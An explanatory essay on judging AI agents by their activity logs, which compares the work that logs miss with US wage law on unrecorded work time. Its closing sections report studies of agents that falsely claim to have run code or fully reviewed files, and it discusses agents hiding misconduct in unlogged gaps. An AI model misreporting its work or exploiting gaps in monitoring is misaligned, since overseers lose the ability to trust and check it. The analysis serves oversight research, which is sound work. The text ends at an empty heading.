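# Monitoring AI agents by their activity logs, and the legitimate work the logs miss

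## What an activity log shows and what it misses

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools. The model is given a task. At each step it calls a tool, for example to open a file or search the web, and reads the result, until it has an answer or runs out of budget. Companies that deploy agents seldom watch them work, but they keep an activity log, which records the visible steps. They often start from this log when they judge how good an agent is, whether it is stuck, or whether it is doing something it should not. Some of an agent's work never appears in the log, so an evaluator who scores the log instead of the result may assume the agent did not do that work, much as software that counts keystrokes may mark an office worker idle while she reads a printed contract.

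### The anatomy of a log

The basic unit of most logs is the tool call. Because the model cannot run anything itself, it writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments. The surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, gives an example in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a tool named get_weather with the argument "Paris", the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model uses that result to answer the user in a sentence.

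The log below is invented, but its field names come from *monitoring usage*, Anthropic's reference for the records that its coding agent, Claude Code, can send to an operator. In the example, a developer has asked for a bug fix.

```
10:00:00  user_prompt    prompt_length=212
10:01:34  api_request    duration_ms=94000  output_tokens=6100
10:01:34  tool_decision  tool_name=Bash  decision=accept  source=config
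10:01:52  tool_result    tool_name=Bash  success=true  duration_ms=18000
                         tool_result_size_bytes=640
10:01:58  api_request    duration_ms=6000  output_tokens=180
```

The user_prompt line records the length of the request but not its text, unless the operator changes a setting. The api_request line, logged at 10:01:34, shows that the model took 94 seconds and produced 6,100 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. It does not separate the tokens used for reasoning from those used for the command the model then asked to run. The tool_decision line records a permission check. Its source, "config", means that the call was approved automatically, without asking a person, but the line does not show which rule allowed it. The tool_result line shows that Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, ran for 18 seconds, finished without an error and returned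 640 bytes. The default log includes neither the command nor the contents of the output. The last line is for the model's closing message, which was 180 tokens long.

An operator can turn on a setting that makes Anthropic's log store the arguments of each call, though it cuts any single value at 512 characters and the total at roughly 4,000. The same setting adds a field with the full shell command. So if an agent writes a 200-line script to a file and then runs the file, the log keeps only the first lines of the script and the short command that ran it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the common standard, has similar defaults. It recommends recording the tool's name and makes the arguments and results optional. By default, it leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often sensitive and costly to store. Those are good reasons, but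 an operator who keeps the defaults has to judge agents by names, sizes and times.

Some records are fuller than an activity log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, defines a "transcript" as the complete record of a test run, including the reasoning and intermediate results, and an "outcome" as the final state of the environment. A step can appear in a transcript but not in the operator's log, so calling a step "unobserved" always means that a particular monitor didn't observe it.

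### Grading, training and alarms

Evaluators use logs to grade agents. Anthropic's guide has a sample test in which an agent must fix a security flaw in a login system. The test runs unit tests on the repaired code, checks that the agent called tools to read files in the right folder, edit them and run tests, and tracks the number of turns, tool calls and tokens. The guide says it includes all these checks to show the options, and that coding tests in practice mostly rely on unit tests and a quality rubric. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a similar product, which lets developers attach graders to traces (logs that link the steps of one task) and compare many runs to find where a change made the agent worse.

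In reinforcement learning, a developer uses the score as a reward and adjusts the model to score higher, so a bad score changes the agent as well as misdescribing it. If part of the reward comes from steps that show in the log, training pushes the model towards showing steps. Anthropic reports a milder version of this from its work on web search, where a test that covers only the cases where an agent should search may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The team was refining prompts and tests, so the case is an analogy, but the pressure is in the same direction.

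Operators also use logs to raise alarms. In a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a team that runs agents in production describes automatically checking every finished trace for duration, cost, number of tool calls and loops, and sending anomalous sessions to a human reviewer. Anthropic suggests alerts on cost spikes and unusual token consumption. These alarms mostly fire on too much activity, and a grader with a limit on turns has the same bias (the testing guide's sample for a customer-support agent allows ten). So not all log-based scores favour busy agents. The worry about unobserved work applies to scores based on the assumption that visible steps are a sign of effort, or that a lack of logged activity is a sign of trouble.

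### Legitimate work that leaves little or no record

Unobserved work is legitimate when the agent had permission to do it and it served the assigned task. There are at least seven kinds of legitimate unobserved work, and they differ considerably in what evidence they leave.

The largest gap is probably reasoning text that the monitor never receives. Current models write out a long chain of thought before they act, and their makers mostly withhold it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current models return this text blank by default. A developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes reasoning tokens that are also hidden from the developer, though the response reports their exact number, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If an agent uses 5,000 tokens to work out why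 two database writes collide, the log shows only a pause and a token count. Monitors that read the reasoning would catch more of this work.

Some computation inside the model produces no text. A model whose training data contained a certain bug many times may read a function and write the corrected line at once, without any text recording how it recognised the bug. Similarly, in Anthropic's search tests, the correct behaviour for an agent asked who founded Apple is to answer from existing knowledge without searching.

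An activity log can also miss the individual steps that an agent packs into one script. *AgentSight* (2025) presents a tool that monitors agents at the operating-system level, where an instruction to find and fix a bug in an authentication module can appear as a series of file reads, compiler runs and test runs. The agent's log has a line for each of these steps if the agent makes them as separate calls, but it shows only one Bash call if the agent puts them all in a single shell script.

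Work by sub-agents and background jobs is missed when their logs aren't joined to the main agent's. Logs within one product can be joined well. Claude Code's traces, for example, place a sub-agent's calls under the call that started it, and a summary event gives the total number of tools the sub-agent used. Joining logs from different systems is harder. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that standard audit logs and traces record local actions well but lack the information to reconstruct everything done under one delegation. If an agent hands a twenty-minute test run to a company build server that keeps its log elsewhere, the agent's own log is blank for those twenty minutes.

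Reuse of memory or earlier results is easy to miss because the original work happened in another session. An agent that fixed a similar bug yesterday may start from its notes and need a third of the steps. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that standard traces do not capture where a piece of reasoning came from or how fresh a memory is. The paper focuses on harmful reuse, such as a stale memory at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18, but the same omission hides useful reuse. Permission is especially important here. Reading a project's version history is good practice in ordinary software work, but Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the history left by earlier trials.

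Waiting also leaves a gap in the log. An agent may be waiting for a long build to finish or for a person to approve a command, and if its instructions require approval, it is right to wait. Claude Code's optional traces record the approval wait as a separate entry, while a plain list of events shows only two timestamps far apart.

Finally, logs can miss work because the logging itself fails. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, when the program cannot deliver its records, by default it drops them silently and the agent keeps running. It sends events in batches every five seconds and metrics every sixty, and any records still waiting to be sent are lost if the process is killed. The CNCF post recommends accepting such losses so that a tool never has to wait for the logging server. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the existing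 metrics, logs and traces of agent systems "often unreliable, incomplete, or semantically insufficient".

### What else can leave the same gap

None of this justifies assuming the best about an agent. The tool_result line in the log above, with its 18 seconds and 640 bytes, is consistent with four different events. The command may have run the project's whole test suite. It may have run one test out of sixty, in which case the agent skipped work. It may have built the project and then printed a false report of passing tests, which is invented work. Or it may have run every test and also copied a file of passwords to an outside address, which is misconduct that the agent concealed.

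Checking the result separates some of these cases. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a travel-booking agent that announces a booking at the end of its transcript, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. That check exposes invented work. It exposes skipped work only if the omission left a defect that the check covers, and it doesn't catch the problem with the passwords, because the bug fix itself is fine.

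### Two agents and one fix

Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug and the same permissions, and each delivers the same correct fix after ten minutes. Both make one tool call per turn. Agent A makes 40 calls of about 12 seconds each, so its tools run for eight minutes and the model writes for two. Agent B makes four calls of 15 seconds each and reasons for the other nine minutes, including seven before its first call.

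| Score or alarm computed from the log | Agent A | Agent B | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tool calls | 40 | 4 | A, by ten to one |
| Active time, tools only | 8 minutes | 1 minute | A, by eight to one |
| Active time, tools and model output | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Neither |
| Alarm after five minutes without a tool call | Quiet | Fires | A |
| Limit of ten turns | Fails | Passes | B |

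Since the fixes are identical, every difference in the table comes from the measurement. The two rows for active time use different definitions. Claude Code's own active-time counter, as Anthropic defines it, includes both generating responses and running tools, and under that definition B loses nothing. An operator who builds a similar counter from tool_result lines alone gets the eight-to-one ranking, perhaps without noticing that they have chosen a different definition. B could close most of that gap by making 36 more calls that change nothing. A grader that requires particular tools could also fail B if B ran the tests from inside a shell script and the grader checks for a call to a dedicated test tool.

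### The systematic penalty

The example suggests a definition. Let $V$ be the true value of a piece of work, $P$ whether the agent had permission for all of it, $O$ the share of it that appears in the record the monitor reads, and $S$ the score. An activity score carries a systematic penalty if, for some lower visibility $o'$ and higher visibility $o$,

$$E[S \mid V=v,\ P=p,\ O=o'] \;<\; E[S \mid V=v,\ P=p,\ O=o],$$

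where the work differs in nothing else that bears on the score. In words: at equal value and equal permission, the expected score falls as visibility falls. One direct test would be to take a finished run, delete half the lines of its log and score it again. The work has not changed, so if the score drops reliably, the lost visibility caused the drop.

Random error is a different fault, and repeated grading averages it out. A language model acting as grader may give the same log a seven today and an eight tomorrow, an inconsistency Anthropic lists among the weaknesses of such graders. Averaging doesn't help Agent B, because ranking by call count puts B second every time. Some consistent errors occur however much of the work is visible. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer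 was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and made the test harness less restrictive.

A preference for work that others can check may be entirely justified. A bank might tell an agent that every test run must appear in an audit trail. Keeping the record is then part of the assignment, so an agent that neglects it has delivered less, and the comparison at equal value no longer applies. The case is harder when an evaluator never asked for a record but marks down thin logs anyway, reasoning that they come more often from agents that skipped steps. That reasoning may be right on average, but Agent B still receives less than Agent A for the same fix, which is a penalty by the definition above. Whether the penalty is worth imposing depends on how often a gap in the log hides something bad and on what else the evaluator can check.

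## How wage law treats work that the clock does not record

*The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022) describes Carol Kraemer, a finance executive who took a remote job at $200 an hour and noticed that her first paychecks were low. Her employer paid only for the minutes in which its software detected activity. The software did not detect her doing sums on paper, reading a printout or thinking about a problem, and that time counted only if the company approved it as "manual time". She also oversaw more than a dozen people, and mentoring them did not always leave a digital trace.

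The software, WorkSmart, belonged to Crossover, a firm that hired and managed staff for ESW Capital, a Texas group of software companies. According to a New York Times investigation, the company logged a 40-hour week in ten-minute blocks, and at an unpredictable moment in each block a camera captured the worker's face and screen. Some managers tolerated a few bad snapshots, but beyond those, a pause at the wrong moment could cost a worker ten minutes of pay. Random snapshots estimate screen time fairly well, since someone who is away for a tenth of the time will lose about a tenth of the blocks. But they undercount work on paper however many the camera takes, so for Kraemer the error did not average out. She said she had to spend 55 or 60 hours at the computer to get 40 hours counted, so the record would have missed between a quarter and a third of her time. She spent some of that time chatting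 with colleagues, so the figure is an upper limit on her unpaid work.

UnitedHealth Group, the health insurer, used a similar measure on social workers. Jessica Hornig, who supervised about two dozen social workers and therapists, told the newspaper that their laptops marked them "idle" when they stopped typing for more than a short while. They stopped typing to talk to patients about drug addiction and to visit treatment facilities. Their performance reviews rated their time spent digitally engaged from 1 to 5, and the rating affected their pay. Hornig's team spent hours each week assembling other records to show what they had done. A spokesman for Optum, a division of the company, said that it considers several factors and that no single measure fully captures performance. In an interview for Marketplace's *Some employers are using software to remotely monitor worker productivity* (2022),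 Kantor summed up the general complaint as "the measurements are wrong".

### Kraemer's suit

Kraemer sued Crossover, ESW Capital and Trilogy Enterprises in a federal court in Texas on May 5, 2021. According to the PacerMonitor docket, *Kraemer v. Crossover Market, LLC et al* (2021), the companies answered the complaint in June. In September the judge, Lee Yeakel, cancelled the first pretrial conference and told the parties to file dismissal papers, which suggests that they had already reached a deal. On November 17 they jointly requested a dismissal with prejudice, meaning that Kraemer could not bring the same claim again, and Yeakel closed the case five days later. Kraemer may not disclose the settlement amount.

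No court ruled on whether an employer may refuse to pay for thinking that its software cannot detect. A judge would probably have had to decide first whether Kraemer was an employee, because nearly everyone Crossover hired was a contractor and federal wage law does not protect contractors. Her high rate would also have limited her federal claim to overtime. If the company paid her $8,000 for 40 counted hours and she worked 55, she still earned about $145 an hour, far above the federal minimum of $7.25.

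### Work that an employer permits

The main federal wage statute, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 (FLSA), requires employers to pay covered employees at least the minimum wage, and one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. Compensable time is time that the law requires an employer to pay for, whether or not a clock recorded it. The Act defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", so an employer can owe pay for work that nobody requested. If a manager knows, or has reason to believe, that an employee is finishing reports at home, those hours are compensable. Under the Labor Department's regulations, a manager who does not want the work done must see that it stops, and announcing a rule against it is not enough.

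Some compensable time involves no visible activity. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a case about firefighters who stayed overnight at a meatpacking plant in case of an alarm, the Supreme Court distinguished an employee who is "engaged to wait" from one who "waited to be engaged". The employer must pay an employee who is engaged to wait, because it is using the employee's time even if nothing happens. The distinction depends on whether the employee can use the time for their own purposes. The regulations give the example of a stenographer who reads a book while waiting for dictation. She is working, although a keystroke counter would record nothing. A truck driver who reaches New York at noon and is completely released from duty until six is not working during those six hours.

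### Preliminary activities

Congress narrowed the definition of paid work in 1947. The year before, in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery*, the Supreme Court had held that pottery workers were entitled to pay for time spent on the employer's premises walking to their benches and preparing to start work. Within months, unions and employees filed more than 1,500 suits seeking nearly $6 billion for similar time. Congress responded with the Portal-to-Portal Act, which excuses employers from paying for travel to the place where the main work happens and for activities "preliminary" or "postliminary" to that work.

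Despite this exclusion, an activity before or after the main job still counts if it is "integral and indispensable" to the job. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that workers at a battery plant were entitled to pay for changing clothes and showering because they handled toxic materials. It also held that meatpackers were entitled to pay for sharpening their knives.

*Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014) tightened this test. Warehouse workers in Nevada, who retrieved and packed goods for Amazon customers, had to pass through an anti-theft screening after each shift, which they said took about 25 minutes a day. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the employer did not have to pay for that time. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an activity is integral and indispensable only if it is an intrinsic element of the work the employee was hired for and the employee cannot do that work without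 it. The workers could have packed boxes without being screened. It made no difference that the employer required the screening, or that a few more guards might have shortened it.

In *Busk*, the Court held that the 25 minutes were not part of the job, so a perfect record of them would not have changed the result. Kraemer's thinking is different because employers hire finance executives to analyse company finances, and doing that analysis on paper does not make it a preliminary activity under the Portal-to-Portal Act.

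### Who must prove what

*Mt. Clemens* is still the leading case on missing records, because Congress overturned its treatment of walking time but left its rules of proof alone. To calculate pay, the pottery company rounded each punch-in forward and each punch-out back to the quarter hour. An employee who punched in at 6:46, out for lunch at 12:14, in again at 12:46 and out at 4:14 was paid for eight hours, 56 minutes less than the time they were punched in. The time cards did not separate work from walking and waiting, so nobody could say exactly how much of those 56 minutes was work. A lower court had rejected the workers' estimate as too imprecise.

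The Supreme Court set out a sequence of burdens. Suppose an employer pays an hourly caseworker based on her keyboard activity, and the software credits her with 38 hours a week. She says she also counsels patients away from the keyboard for about 90 minutes a day.

1. The caseworker must prove that she did some work without proper pay. Appointment lists and a colleague's testimony might be enough. Pointing to a blank stretch in the software's record would not be.
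2. If the employer kept accurate records, she can prove the amount from them. If its records are inadequate, she needs only enough evidence to support the amount "as a matter of just and reasonable inference". A diary of two typical weeks, showing between 80 and 100 minutes of counselling a day, might do.
3. The employer must then either produce evidence of the precise amount, such as door records from the clinics, or show that her inference is unreasonable, perhaps because she picked two unusually busy weeks.
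4. If the employer does neither, the court may award damages even though the figure is approximate. At 90 minutes a day she worked 45.5 hours, and the employer owes her five and a half hours of overtime.

The Court gave two reasons for easing the worker's burden of proof. First, the FLSA requires the employer to keep records, and the employer is in a better position to know what work its staff do. Second, if imprecise evidence defeated the claim, an employer could gain by keeping bad records. But the Court relaxed only the proof of how much work the worker did. It did not presume that unrecorded time was work, so the worker still has to prove that there was unpaid work.

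Employers can also win when the worker ignored a reasonable way to report the time. In *White v. Baptist Memorial Health Care* (2012), a nurse sued a hospital that automatically deducted a meal break from each shift unless staff noted in a log that they had missed it. She knew of the log and had been paid when she used it, but she later stopped. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the hospital because it had no reason to know about the later missed breaks. A category like Crossover's "manual time" could therefore protect an employer if staff can use it in practice. Employees told the Times that managers did not always encourage requests for manual time.

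### Filling a gap from a sample

*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) extended the reasoning of *Mt. Clemens* to more than 3,000 workers at once. Employees at a pork plant in Iowa put on protective gear before their shifts and took it off afterwards. Tyson did not record how long this took. It paid some employees for a flat four minutes a day, later changed to between four and eight, and paid others nothing for this time.

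The workers' expert, Kenneth Mericle, made 744 video observations of employees putting on and removing gear. He estimated that this took an average of 18 minutes a day in the cutting and retrimming departments and 21.25 minutes in the slaughtering department. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added those averages to each employee's timesheet to see who had passed 40 hours. Leaving aside the minutes Tyson already paid for, a cutter with 39 hours and 15 minutes on the timesheet over five shifts would gain 90 minutes and reach 40 hours and 45 minutes, while a cutter with 38 hours would reach only 39.5 and have no overtime claim. Fox found that 212 employees had no claim even with the added time. She put total damages at about $6.7 million. The jury awarded about $2.9 million. It had decided, among other things, that changing gear at meal breaks did not count.

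Tyson objected that the average hid differences between employees, since some wore more gear than others and some were faster. The Supreme Court upheld the award six to two. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a single employee suing alone could have used Mericle's study to fill the gap left by Tyson's missing records, so a group of employees could use it too. This reasoning applied because the employees did similar jobs in the same plant under the same pay policy. The Court declined to approve sampling in general, and Tyson had not challenged the study's methods at trial.

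The sample was more useful for estimating the total owed than for dividing it among employees. The jury awarded less than half of what Fox had calculated and did not say which daily average it accepted. If the true average was well below 18 minutes, some employees whom Fox counted as working overtime never reached 40 hours. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the judgment but doubted that the trial court could identify those employees and keep them from sharing in the award.

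### The Labor Department on keystrokes

None of these cases concerned software that infers work from activity. Jessica Looman, then head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, addressed such software in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman, 2024), a guidance document for the department's investigators issued as Field Assistance Bulletin 2024-1. She wrote that systems that measure keystrokes, eye movements or internet browsing are "not determinative" of whether time counts as hours worked. An employer still has to ask whether it suffered or permitted the employee to work during that time, and it must pay for hours worked even when productivity is low.

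Looman also described several ways automated records go wrong. A system that fills in a 30-minute meal break from past habits will underpay an employee who skips lunch on a busy day. A location tracker that starts the clock at a building site will miss a construction worker's earlier stop to collect tools at headquarters. Scheduling software may leave a hotel housekeeper waiting for her next room. If she must stay nearby without knowing when it will come, she is generally "engaged to wait," which means the time is paid. Breaks of 20 minutes or less generally count as paid time too, so an employer may owe wages even for time correctly labeled "idle."

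The bulletin is no longer in force. President Biden's executive order on AI had called for it, and President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. The U.S. Department of Labor's list, *Field Assistance Bulletins*, marks the bulletin as withdrawn for that reason. The withdrawal removed an instruction to investigators but did not change the statute or the regulations that Looman cited on permitted work, waiting and short breaks. No regulation dealt specifically with keystrokes. In her sentence about them, Looman applied the old definition of work to a new kind of evidence. An employee can still make that argument in court, but without the department's endorsement.

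Two earlier bulletins on remote work remain on the list with no notice of withdrawal. Under the one from August 2020, an employer must use reasonable diligence to learn of unscheduled work, which it can usually do by giving staff a reasonable procedure for reporting their hours. If an employee does not use the procedure, the employer generally need not search records of when work devices were in use to find the missing time. An employer still cannot rely on a lack of keyboard activity to prove that nobody worked.

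### Where courts disagree

Workers and employers have recently disagreed in court over whether time spent starting a computer counts as paid work. In *Cadena v. Customer Connexx*, call-centre staff clocked in through a program on their computers, so the clock could not record the time they spent starting them. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that starting the computer was integral and indispensable to their work. The Tenth Circuit had sided with workers in a similar case in 2021.

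*Cadena* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2024 on a different issue, the rule that employers need not pay for trivial amounts of time. According to a summary by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, the court considered how regular the extra work was, how much time it added up to, and how hard it would be to record. Estimates of the extra time ranged from a few seconds to 30 minutes a shift. The employer had to show that the time was trivial, and the judges noted that it could have put a physical punch clock near the workstations. The employer had a manual process for correcting recorded time, but employees who used it too often risked a reprimand. The court sent the case back for further proceedings without deciding how much the company owed.

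A federal trial judge in Ohio, Douglas Cole, took a different view on September 4, 2025, in *Lott v. Recker Consulting*. The employees answered patients' calls from home. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, reported that the employees often needed five to ten minutes to log in and open their programs. Cole held that paid time began when they started the first program integral to the job, such as the phone system or the medical records, rather than when they turned on the computer or entered a password. He reasoned that a person who switches on a home computer may read the news or play a game as easily as work.

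Lawyers disagreed about whether the location should matter. The workers' attorney, Matthew Turner, told Bloomberg Law (*Remote Workday Ruling Reignites Pay Debate, Boosts Employers*, 2025) that Cole had not adequately explained why being at home made a difference. Tanvir Rahman, who also represents workers, pointed out that people can also read the news on the clock, and that employers can deal with it. Tal Burnovski Yeyni, who defends employers, compared switching on the computer to parking in the office garage and taking the elevator. *Busk* partly supports Cole, since an activity does not become integral merely because the job requires it. But his point about other uses also applies to a computer in a call centre. If the concern is that remote staff read the news before they start, the employer could check how long they take between switching on the computer and opening the phone system.

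Cole let the workers' complaint about rounding go forward. Their timekeeping system rounded punches to the nearest quarter hour, and the handbook told staff to clock in no more than five minutes early and clock out no more than seven minutes late. Every permitted early arrival and late departure therefore rounded to the scheduled shift, so an employee could lose up to 12 minutes a day, or an hour over a five-day week. Rounding could also have favoured employees who arrived late, but the handbook penalised lateness.

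State law can require pay for time that federal law lets employers leave unpaid. Amazon required staff at its Illinois warehouses to pass a COVID-19 screening before clocking in, which the plaintiffs said took 10 to 15 minutes on average. A federal trial court dismissed their claims, citing the federal exclusion for preliminary activities. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit asked the Illinois Supreme Court whether the state's wage law contained the same exclusion. On March 19, 2026, in *Johnson v. Amazon.com Services*, the state court answered that it did not. Illinois counts as work all the time that an employer requires an employee to be on its premises (Maatman, Riley and Zmick, 2026, *Illinois Supreme Court Rules That Employees Must Be Paid For Pre-Shift COVID-19*).

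In November 2026, the hospital group Mayo Clinic settled a related dispute with Minnesota by agreeing to pay $906,088.88 in back wages to employees who answer patients' calls and schedule appointments, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures $900K settlement with Mayo Clinic* (2026). The state's investigation found unpaid work before and after shifts, including starting computers and finishing calls. Slashdot's *Mayo Clinic To Give Appointment Workers 5 Paid Minutes a Day* (2026), quoting CBS News, reported that Mayo would stop rounding hours and add five paid minutes to the start of each shift. Mayo said it disagreed with the Attorney General's position but preferred to spend the money on staff rather than lawyers. Neither side announced how many employees the deal covers or how far back the unpaid time goes, so the total cannot be converted into minutes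 per shift. Like Tyson's four minutes, Mayo's five are a flat allowance, which will be fair only if it is close to the time that start-up actually takes.

### Why employers monitor anyway

Some employees claim pay for time they did not work. Former supervisors at Crossover told the Times that the software had exposed people watching pornography, programming for other companies during paid hours, and subcontracting their assignments to cheaper workers. Some used bots to mimic typing. An employer that pays remote staff by the hour has a strong interest in detecting this, which is hard to do from another city.

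Monitoring can also help honest workers. Marisa Goldenberg, who ran a division of the company Kraemer joined, said the tools let her focus on results instead of impressions. Allina Health, a Minnesota nonprofit, began scoring its hospice chaplains by points, with as little as one point for visiting a dying patient and a quarter of a point for phoning grieving relatives. Its director of hospice said that workloads became more balanced and patient satisfaction rose. Two chaplains quit because they thought the points kept them from patients who needed them. A February 2023 article listed on *Kraemer v. Crossover Market, LLC et al* (2021), Law360's page tracking Kraemer's case, reports that lawyers also disagree about surveillance. Management's lawyers said it can help resolve wage disputes, while advocates for workers said it can lead to underpayment. Both can be right, since door records would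 settle the dispute in the caseworker example and a keystroke count would only confuse it.

The fraud examples support monitoring in general better than they support activity scores. A keystroke counter gives a full score to a bot that mimics typing and no score to a social worker listening to a patient. It also can't distinguish a subcontractor's typing from the employee's. To catch either kind of fraud, an employer needs screenshots, identity checks or a review of the finished work. Keystroke counts do catch an employee who walks away, but they also reward workers for looking busy. Kraemer admitted to doing mindless tasks to accumulate clicks, and *Bosses giving up the return-to-office fight have found another way to win* (Berger, 2022) cites a finding that knowledge workers spend about 67 extra minutes a day showing that they are online.

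Some employers have relaxed their rules but still measure idle time. Amazon used to record every pause by its warehouse workers as "time off task". By 2022 it had stopped using the term and told managers to look only into idle periods longer than 15 minutes. Wage law allows this kind of inquiry. An employer that finds someone spent the afternoon playing video games can discipline or dismiss them, but it may not treat a lack of keystrokes as proof that a covered employee did not work.

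### What carries over to AI agents

Agent logs miss work in almost the same way as employee time records. Kraemer reading a printout and an agent reasoning for seven minutes before its first tool call are both doing their jobs, but a count of clicks or calls misses both. The clock in *Cadena* could not record the start-up of the machine it ran on, just as an agent's log cannot record events before logging starts or after it fails.

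The cases also distinguish whether something happened from whether it counts, two questions that a single score tends to merge. In *Mt. Clemens* the records did not show how much work the employees had done. In *Busk* the parties could have agreed on every minute and still disagreed about pay. The same distinction applies when an agent spends five unlogged minutes reading a software project's history. A fuller log would show that the agent read it, but whether the agent was allowed to read it depends on the instructions.

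Sampling may work even better for AI agents than it did at Tyson. An operator could record a few hundred runs in full detail, measure how much work the ordinary log misses, and use the result to correct scores for similar runs. The conditions that Kennedy relied on would still apply, because a sample of short bug fixes is of little use for estimating the unlogged work in a week-long research task. An average also would not show whether a particular agent did the work, which was Roberts's concern about individual employees.

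The entitlement to pay does not carry over to AI agents. Congress passed the FLSA to protect people who need wages and who often have little power to bargain with an employer. An agent receives no wage and loses no personal time when an operator underrates its work, so the reason for some of the most generous rules does not apply. An employer must pay for an hour of slow work, but an operator has no such duty to an agent that spends an hour of computing time on a one-minute job. The operator may reasonably prefer a faster agent. The reasons to score agents accurately come from the operator's own interests, such as choosing the better agent and not training agents to look busy.

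The closest human parallel to an agent's score may lie mostly outside wage law. UnitedHealth's social workers complained of low ratings that reduced their pay. The FLSA guarantees minimum wages and overtime to the employees it covers, but not accurate performance reviews, and it exempts many salaried professionals from overtime. When a court orders back pay for unrecorded hours, it does not decide how the employer should rate the people who worked them.

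The risks also differ. In a wage case, the usual worry about unrecorded time is that the employee did nothing, and the employer's loss is roughly the pay for that time. An agent with access to a company's systems could copy passwords in an unlogged minute, and the harm would not depend on the length of the gap. *Mt. Clemens* put the risk of poor records on the party with the duty to keep them, but the dispute was over money that a court could award later. That is one reason for caution before applying its burden of proof to agents.

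Operators also have remedies that employers lack. Kraemer cannot repeat a workday from 2019 so that her employer can record her notepad work, and filming everything she did at the time would have been intolerable. An operator can restore an agent's files to their starting state, give it the same task again and record every command, file change and network connection. This is often easier than arguing about what a sparse log implies. However, the agent may take a different route the second time, and its original reasoning text usually stays hidden. Even if a rerun shows that the agent can fix the bug honestly in ten minutes, confirming that it did so the first time requires a record made during that run.

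## The case for crediting only recorded work

One way to handle missing records is to give an agent no credit for work until a record shows it. This rule doesn't treat a gap as proof of misconduct, and the agent can still get credit if someone later produces evidence of the work, much as Crossover's staff could apply for "manual time". The argument for the rule is that overseers have to answer for the work they approve, and they can do that only if they or somebody else can check it. For example, a manager who signs off on an agent's security review has to answer for it if an attacker later gets in.

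Crediting only recorded work matters most when the result doesn't show whether the work was done. If an agent fixes a bug, tests can show whether the fix works, so Agent B's seven minutes of silent reasoning need no proof. But if an agent reviews 80 files and reports no security flaws, its report may read the same whether the agent opened all 80 or only six, so the overseer needs a record of which files it opened.

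Defenders of the rule can also cite the concern in *Mt. Clemens* that a party could benefit from keeping bad records. An agent often controls how much its log shows, for instance by choosing between ten separate tool calls and one long script. If gaps in the log earn as much credit as visible work, training gives the agent no incentive to choose the option that somebody can check.

### Work that agents report but never did

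In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without giving it a tool for running code. The model still claimed to have run Python programs, in one case on a laptop outside the chat, and often defended such claims when challenged. That model is now well out of date, but later agents make the same kind of false claim.

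Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Nothing prevented the agents from finishing, since the tools worked and the files fitted within the amount of text each model can process at once. The researchers counted a file as "touched" if a tool call returned at least one line found only in that file. They then compared the touched files with the claims in the agent's final report.

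Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the rest it admitted it. The share of incomplete runs that misled the reader ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap in coverage missed even more, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would know to look again.

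These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues built large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. For everyday use, they cite Tang and colleagues, who examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. Their share of all sessions could be much lower.

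Other researchers have found invented work in different settings. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of success with the final state of a database in AppWorld, a test of agents on tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that twice claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it, then created two real calendar events from the unconfirmed details. Another agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. The paper recommends judging a run by what the tools observed and what the agent produced, which is close to the rule defenders want.

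The review study also shows how an operator could apply the rule unfairly. Many agents handed some files to sub-agents (Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs), and the programs that run the agents store sub-agents' activity in different ways. Smyth and colleagues collected those separate records and counted a file as touched if any sub-agent had read from it. An operator who checked only the main agent's log could have accused an honest agent of inventing a review that its sub-agents had done.

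### How far agents admit their own shortcuts

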